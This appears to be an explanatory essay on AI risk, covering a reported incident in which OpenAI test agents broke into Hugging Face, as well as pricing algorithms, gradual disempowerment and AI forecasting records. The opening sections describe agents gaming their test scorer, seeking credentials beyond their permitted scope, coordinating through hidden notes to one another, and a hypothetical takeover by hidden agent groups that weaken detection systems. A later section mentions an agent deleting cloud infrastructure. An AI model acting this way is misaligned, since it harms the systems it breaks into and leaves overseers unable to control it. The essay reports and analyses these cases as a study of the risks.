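### A new goal or an old one pursued too hard?

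OpenAI first explained that the agents had pursued their assigned goal too hard, going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, before the detailed reports came out, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward similarly said that the AI had cheated to do what it was asked (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos also explained that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

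The agents' reasoning mostly supports this reading, since nearly all of those in the sample wanted to know how their test was scored. However, the reading needs correcting on one point, because the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and so were not simply following instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* distinguishes what an AI is told to do from what its training rewards. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them.

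By August, OpenAI was listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. The case that agents took on a new goal rests on OpenAI's report that some stopped considering what would help with their own task and instead sought access, information and credentials for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Platformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that such systems can "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping".

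An agent that gives up its own chance of passing is no longer pursuing its assigned goal in any ordinary sense. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained models to collaborate on shared tasks, and this habit may have carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. The group's projects were still mostly about passing ExploitGym. The evidence therefore fits a change from "pass my test" to "help us pass our tests" better than the kind of change Totschnig describes, in which an agent comes to reject its original goal. Nobody at OpenAI chose the wider aim, and an observer who knew only the instructions would not have predicted it.

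Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also took a middle position in July. He told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as the word did not imply malicious goals.

### How much the incident shows

Cotra considers the incident far more serious than earlier cases of AI cheating. She wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario that worries her, agents keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruit newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. She expects leading agents to be able to take the first step, setting up such a group, within about six months of the August report, but that forecast does not cover a takeover.

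The 50% is an impression, since there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have tried harder if people had been their target. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

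Sceptics object mainly to how people describe the incident. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) describes three successive secret AI civilisations. Writing in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio answers that the 1,200 agents were essentially one model run 1,200 times, and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and failed to monitor the results. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may overlook decisions by the company's managers.

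Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that the agents were coordinating as instructed. Both detailed reports contradict this by showing that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Higgins makes a better-supported point that the outside investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's findings support the sceptics on responsibility. In a later test, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also had warnings. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed such messages later that month. But the leaders who handled the first security alert in July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have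 alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

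## How do agents' actions become consequences for society?

A surprising action may have almost no effect on society. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same book. One program charged just under the rival's price and the other charged about 27% more than its rival, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this book's price did pass $23 million. The price did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. Two programs that set the price of a scarce medicine this way could have done a great deal of harm.

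### What enlarges an effect and what damps it

How many mistakes an agent makes before anyone corrects it depends on four things:

errors before correction = agents × decisions per hour × error rate × hours until someone steps in

Suppose a hospital clerk books 10 appointments an hour, gets one in 100 wrong, and has a supervisor who checks the work after eight hours. On average, the supervisor will find 0.8 errors. An agent with the same error rate that books 1,000 appointments an hour will have made 80 errors by then, and if 1,000 hospitals use it, the total is 80,000. Checking every six minutes would reduce the number made before each check to 1,000. The error rate, which testers usually measure, is the same in every case.

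The formula counts errors but doesn't measure how serious they are. A mistake does less damage if the agent can only suggest cancelling an operation than if it can cancel the operation and give the slot to someone else. The damage also grows as people come to rely on the agent. Clerks who trust it may stop keeping their own lists, so they take longer to notice a mistake and have no records to restore the bookings from.

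Other conditions reduce the damage. A hospital that has to compensate patients has a reason to look for errors, and patients may be able to go elsewhere. If hospitals adopt the agent slowly, the first ten can find a flaw before the other 990 install the agent. Human review also helps, but *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that a person who must approve every action tends to approve actions without checking them properly or to lose out to a less careful competitor. It favors audits, automatic stops and reversible actions.

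### Merton's causes of surprise

People were surprised by the results of their own plans long before they had software. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why this happens, all of which apply to a hospital:

- **Ignorance.** The manager doesn't know how family doctors will react to shorter waits, and finding out would cost too much.
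- **Error.** The manager assumes that what worked last year will work again.
- **Immediate interest.** A minister wants shorter lists before an election and doesn't think about what happens afterwards.
- **Basic values.** Officials feel bound to treat patients in strict order, whatever the consequences.
- **Predictions that change behaviour.** The hospital forecasts a short wait, patients rush to join the list, and the wait becomes long.

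None of these requires an AI agent. Delegation isn't new either, since employees have always known things their managers did not. Copies of one agent can share a flaw, and a faulty manual can also spread one mistake to many hospitals, though more slowly.

An aim that comes from training is the best candidate for a new cause. Merton was writing about people who act for a purpose. If training leaves the hospital agent trying to keep the list short rather than get patients treated, its actions serve a purpose that no person had. The manager can't discover that purpose by asking what the developer, the hospital or anyone else wanted.

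### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Fast software can also produce a surprising result while following simple, fixed rules. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered (Los Angeles Times, *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds*, 2010). The crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The sequence below comes from the US regulators' report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) and *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (FOW).

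| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 of them as prices fell quickly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings |
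| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning, and an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price of E-minis steadied |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | E-minis and most shares were back near their earlier prices |

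The fund's program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would therefore sell slowly when few people were trading, which seems cautious. But high-frequency traders were buying its contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop.

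A simplified model shows how strong such a loop can be. Let B be the volume from everyone else in a minute, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m further trades:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + m × sales this minute)

If sales settle at a steady rate, that rate is 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m). When B is 10,000, the program sells 900 contracts a minute if nobody resells them, about 1,640 if each leads to five more trades (m = 5), and 9,000 if each leads to ten (m = 10). If each leads to more than about eleven, sales keep growing. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that there are buyers.

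Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash in much the same way as they had over the previous three days. Someone who had studied them all week could have predicted their behaviour fairly well and still not have foreseen the crash. The important factor was how many contracts they were willing to hold. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000.

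Economists could have foreseen this kind of event. A model published in 2008 had shown how a large sale could overwhelm the traders who normally absorb it and cause a crash without any bad news. The exchange had also expected runaway selling, which is why it had the automatic pause. Nobody could have predicted the day, partly because so many conditions had to coincide. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, wrote that there was no single culprit and pointed to bad economic news from Europe that had made the market nervous. In 2015, US authorities accused a trader in London of placing large orders he never meant to fill, although researchers have doubted that this caused the crash.

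The pause was very effective at calming trading in E-minis, but it didn't cover individual shares. To protect themselves, many small investors had placed standing orders to sell if a share fell below a certain price, and these orders pushed prices down further. Regulators later introduced new limits on trading, including more automatic pauses.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

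The flash crash was over in about half an hour, and everyone could see that something had gone wrong. Neither may be true of software that learns to overcharge. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns $1,000 a day if both prices are high and $600 if both are low. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 that day, but the rival then charges the low price for good. If γ is the weight a station gives to each day compared with the day before, keeping the price high is worthwhile when:

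1,000 ÷ (1 − γ) ≥ 1,500 + 600γ ÷ (1 − γ)

This is true whenever γ is at least 5/9, so two stations that care even moderately about the future can keep prices high without discussing it.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether software would discover this by itself in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had reinforcement learners set prices in a simulated market, where each program's only reward was its own profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers scored the result as follows:

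profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the programs earned as much as a monopolist would. Pairs of programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. For the petrol stations, a score of 0.8 would mean earning $920 a day instead of $600. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than simply failed to learn how to compete.

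The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take centuries at one price a day. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other, and the agents kept prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions considerably affected how high the prices went. Part of the explanation was that the agents set prices to avoid a price war.

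There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors, but not at those without. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, and they could not see how the software worked.

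Economists had known for decades that patient rivals can sustain high prices, and the lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned in *Virtual Competition* (2016) that algorithms might do the same. It was much less clear beforehand that programs could do so without communicating, or that the wording of a prompt would matter so much. The usual checks on high prices are weak here because the software has reduced competition, and laws against price-fixing mostly prohibit agreements, which these programs never made.

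### Gradual disempowerment

High prices suit the firms that own the software, so those firms have little reason to change it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incentives like this could cost humanity its influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument concerns the economy, the state and culture. It runs roughly as follows:

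1. These systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of the work these systems need.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use it, and those that hold back will lose ground.
4. The systems will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so.
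5. A loss of influence in one system will weaken people's influence over the others.
6. People could eventually become unable to direct resources or events, perhaps permanently.

The first step is easy to overlook because every known economy has needed people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Firms pay workers, who then decide what firms should make through what they buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to carry out a cruel order. Harmful ideas have also had limits, because communities ruined by them could not keep spreading them.

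Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil. Governments with large oil revenues can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. The comparison supports the fourth step but also shows that it is not inevitable. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a strong democracy, although it was already one when it found the oil.

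Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI and shared out the money, it would only move the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their say, from a worse one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

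This argument doesn't depend on agents being unpredictable, since people could lose influence even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic because they don't require any single AI system to behave badly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the general direction of society is foreseeable, even though its course and timing are not. Their forecast depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

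### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much and as slowly as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it well are separate steps, and a breakthrough in the first doesn't speed up the last. Nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, electricity had done little for productivity because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

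They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. For example, a widely sold program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will stay in charge. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, more jobs will consist of deciding what it should do and checking that it does it. They doubt that an AI told to make paper clips could take over the world, because one that took orders so literally would cause trouble in some minor job first, and its owner would shut it down. They still consider job losses in some occupations, inequality, surveillance and damage to democracy serious dangers, though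 unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

The two sides disagree most sharply about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in control to lose to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that careless firms often lose. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and closed. They add that regulation can end a race to cut corners by making firms pay for the harm they cause.

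Both can be right about different harms. After a car crash, people know which company to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that neither the market nor regulators have dealt well with social media, where it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm did. A driver who pays too much for petrol because of an algorithm would have similar trouble proving the harm. A slow loss of public influence would be even harder to trace to any one company, so the success of cautious car firms is weak evidence that competition would prevent it.

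### The evidence of 2026

Employment figures so far are consistent with slower change. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that US growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. But national averages can hide losses in particular occupations, and Kapoor and Narayanan had already noted substantial losses among copywriters and translators.

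These figures are poor evidence against gradual disempowerment, because both sides would expect healthy wages in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. A better test would track the measures they propose, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes.

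The speed of adoption is harder to judge. The figure for working hours dates from 2024, before agents could do long tasks, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Companies have also handed over authority faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud computing service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Someone had let the agent make that change before there was evidence that it could be trusted to. Companies also sell models that haven't been shown to be trustworthy, and some of these cheated in more than half of their runs in Gray Swan's tests. Still, Amazon's service came back, which fits the view that people can contain and repair most failures.

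Slow adoption offers little protection against some kinds of harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside a test, so no customer had to adopt them first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals, too, can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for hospitals to reorganise around it. They expect a difficult transition for poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids, and want governments to spend more on protecting them. The pace of adoption is therefore a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than to the damage a single group of agents or attackers could cause.

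### Can people still change their own goals?

People can keep their jobs and still find it harder to decide what their institutions should do. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly within reach and achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it.

AI often gives people more control. A navigation app that detects a closed road lets a driver choose another route in time, and a small manufacturer can use AI to make instructional videos it couldn't afford before. Forecasting tools can alert an institution to trouble early enough for it to change its plans.

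Chin and colleagues describe three ways AI can also reduce control. It can stop people from setting goals at all, for instance if a failure in a communications network prevents a government from meeting. It can lead people to set bad goals, because they overestimate what their tools can do or are used to accepting a machine's advice. It can also make existing goals hard to change, because an organisation has spent so much on a system built for them.

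People may also overreact when an AI system fails. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI system for watching a border becomes unreliable. The government sends troops while engineers repair it, the neighbouring country takes this as a threat, and a military crisis follows. Nobody could have predicted the crisis from the fault alone, because it depended on what the two governments believed about each other.

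This analysis is better at describing how people might lose control than at showing how often they do. It also applies the idea of a goal too loosely in places. Chin and colleagues treat the Kiro outage as an agent resetting some of Amazon's goals, but it looks more like an agent choosing a disastrous way to do its job. The evidence is firmer that people can lose the skills they would need to take a task back. Chin and colleagues cite research in which doctors who regularly used AI during endoscopies became worse at finding growths that can turn into cancer.

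A hospital could run into several of these problems even if its agent works perfectly. Suppose the manager decides after five years that the sickest patients should go first, even if the waiting list gets longer. The agent's contract and software are based on the length of the list, and the clerks who used to judge urgency have left. The manager can predict what the agent will do next week but may need years to change how the hospital prioritizes patients.

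## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

A hospital that signs a five-year contract for an AI agent is relying on a guess about what AI will be like in five years. Many such guesses were published long enough ago that researchers can now compare them with what happened.

Forecasters use several methods. The simplest is to survey experts. In a tournament, forecasters compete and are rewarded for accuracy. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds. Trend extrapolation assumes that a past rate of change will continue. A scenario is a story with dates in which each event leads to the next. Its reasoning is easy to check, but a long story is unlikely to come true in full. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

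### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. With 48% right, its forecasters were well calibrated if they were about half sure of each prediction, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure.

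Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

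In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, a group of experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, which gives a squared-error score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A group of skilled general forecasters had given it a 2.3% chance, for a score of 0.95. If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

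Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 30%, 0.25 by forecasting 50% and 0.30 by forecasting 0%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Both Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, worked through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

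According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either, because nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out, and its survival would be only weak evidence. The experts put the chance of survival at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Both groups would have nearly perfect scores, 0.0009 for the experts and 0.00001 for the superforecasters.

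Short-term questions offered another test. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them concerned results that AI systems achieved on difficult tests. The Brier scores below treat each as a yes-or-no question:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score |
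|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time. The experts did less badly, but the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because language models that improve quickly tend to do so on many tests at once.

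Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected fast progress in the technologies they knew best, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

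Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

### Did accuracy show whose long-term view to trust?

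The institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. Forecasting accuracy up to 2025 therefore gives no basis for choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

This is a weak test because it covers only three years and few of the questions concerned AI. More of the questions can be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

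Even a much better record of forecasting AI test results would support only part of the experts' view. A person who expects extinction must believe both that AI will become very capable and that such an AI would kill everyone. The Olympiad result is evidence for the first belief but provides almost no evidence about the second.

### Capability forecasts since 2025

Since the summer of 2025, the same institute has surveyed a standing group of specialists and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May 2026. In one question, panelists predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4.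 On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise experts expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In 2022, superforecasters had expected progress later than experts did, but now they expected it slightly sooner. Both groups still thought artificial general intelligence was far off, with medians of 2050 and 2047 if it arrives this century. The definition required an AI to beat nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

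The Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, were a harder test. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. In September 2026, 14 months after the Olympiad result, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help. Anyone on the panel who expected such a proof in the 2030s was wrong by years. But a proof has a precise goal and a computer can check it, so this success is weaker evidence about how soon AI could run a hospital.

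### The "AI 2027" scenario

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The project's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares the first months of the scenario with what happened. It also cites an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses in more detail.

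| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5% |
| 88% on the same test by the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 81% |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion in June 2025 | *AI 2027* | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year | *AI 2027* | About $20 billion |
| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies | AI Digest survey | About twice the forecast |

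Overall, the authors estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They then stretched the rest of the story to fit. The scenario's rapid advance begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months:

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

The 65% figure comes from averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. Another scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, judged 53 predictions in April 2026 and gave 27 of them one of its three favourable ratings, but ten of those were only "on track" and had not yet come true.

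FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress than the scenario described, reports that three of the scenario's authors moved towards the company's view during 2025. Two of them moved back in early 2026.

### The acceleration of AI research

*AI 2027* also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast. At the start of that year this looked too optimistic, because a controlled trial had found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI doubled their coding speed, but coding is only part of research.

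METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined set of benchmarks (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

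The scenario's figure of 1.9 measures the effect of AI on software research, while METR's 1.9 measures the growth of test scores from all causes. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the growth rate to about 1.7 times the old rate. But scores also depend on computing power, so AI may have sped up the research itself by more than that. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

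That is plausible for Anthropic, but the evidence has large gaps. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it covers only tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much weight it deserves.

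Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. The expert panel's median forecast for a less demanding milestone was 2050. Trend extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but mostly on quantities that change slowly, and a year of acceleration at one company is a short trend to extrapolate.

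Even a company with full access to its own data can be late to recognise a change. Anthropic has a safety threshold that applies when it sees AI doubling the speed of research or expects this to happen. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed it by early November, and on 10 November the company said it had, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an earlier warning threshold.

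### Forecasts of conduct

People have made far fewer numerical forecasts of how AI systems will behave than of what they will be able to do. *AI 2027* forecast some behavior in words, describing models that flatter researchers and, in staged demonstrations, hide evidence that they have failed at a task. Its authors judge that most of their predictions in words, including those about behavior, were on pace. But models already flattered users in April 2025, so predicting flattery took little foresight. The scenario also predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its authors concede a possible exception in July 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts.

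Forecasters did worse with new kinds of misbehaviour. A survey tested whether experts could predict emergent misalignment, and they failed to. Cotra misread the Hugging Face attack even after it had happened. Tests of a particular model can predict its behaviour fairly well, but only the kinds of behaviour that testers already know to measure.

*AI 2027 Tracker* argues that dangers have been arriving before the capabilities the scenario expected to produce them. If so, people who plan to act once AI reaches a certain level of ability may act too late. This is one interpretation of a scorecard rather than a measured trend, though the Hugging Face attack fits it.

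### What 272 experts expected from AI with its own goals

The largest recent attempt to quantify such dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only those in their own fields. One risk was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 experts claimed expertise.

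For every risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information, but not AI with its own goals.

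Risks with the same average severity can have different chances of causing a catastrophe. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has an average of 3, and so does one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. The experts gave AI with its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. They gave false information a 12.8% chance, although it ranked higher on average severity. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate for AI with its own goals fell to 9%.

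The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. They defined dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe (21.5%), to include harm from misaligned systems. An expert worried about an AI that seeks power and can hack could have counted the same disaster under either category.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly from risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. They still disagreed after reading one another's reasons over three rounds. Some of the disagreement was about whether AI has goals at all. One expert wrote that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model" rather than from the AI's own goals. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database as a step in a larger job. The second expert was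 willing to call the deletion a goal, whether or not it resembled a human one, because it conflicted with what people wanted.

Two experts could therefore expect the same accidents and still give different probabilities, because only one would count them as AI pursuing its own goals. A third expert thought there would be many narrow systems, each causing limited damage by pursuing something like profit or user engagement, and so gave lower probabilities to both harmless and catastrophic outcomes.

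The percentages also need care because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than most, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they never asked about the combined chance, so the percentages can't simply be combined. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 if those risks were independent. The 17% also isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction.

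### Forecasts of social effects

Forecasts about AI's effects on society have the shortest record, and the clearest results concern money. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters overestimated AI's coding scores in 2025 but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. These results show that social effects can be only loosely related to capability. Someone who had known the true scores in advance might have lowered their revenue forecast, making it less accurate.

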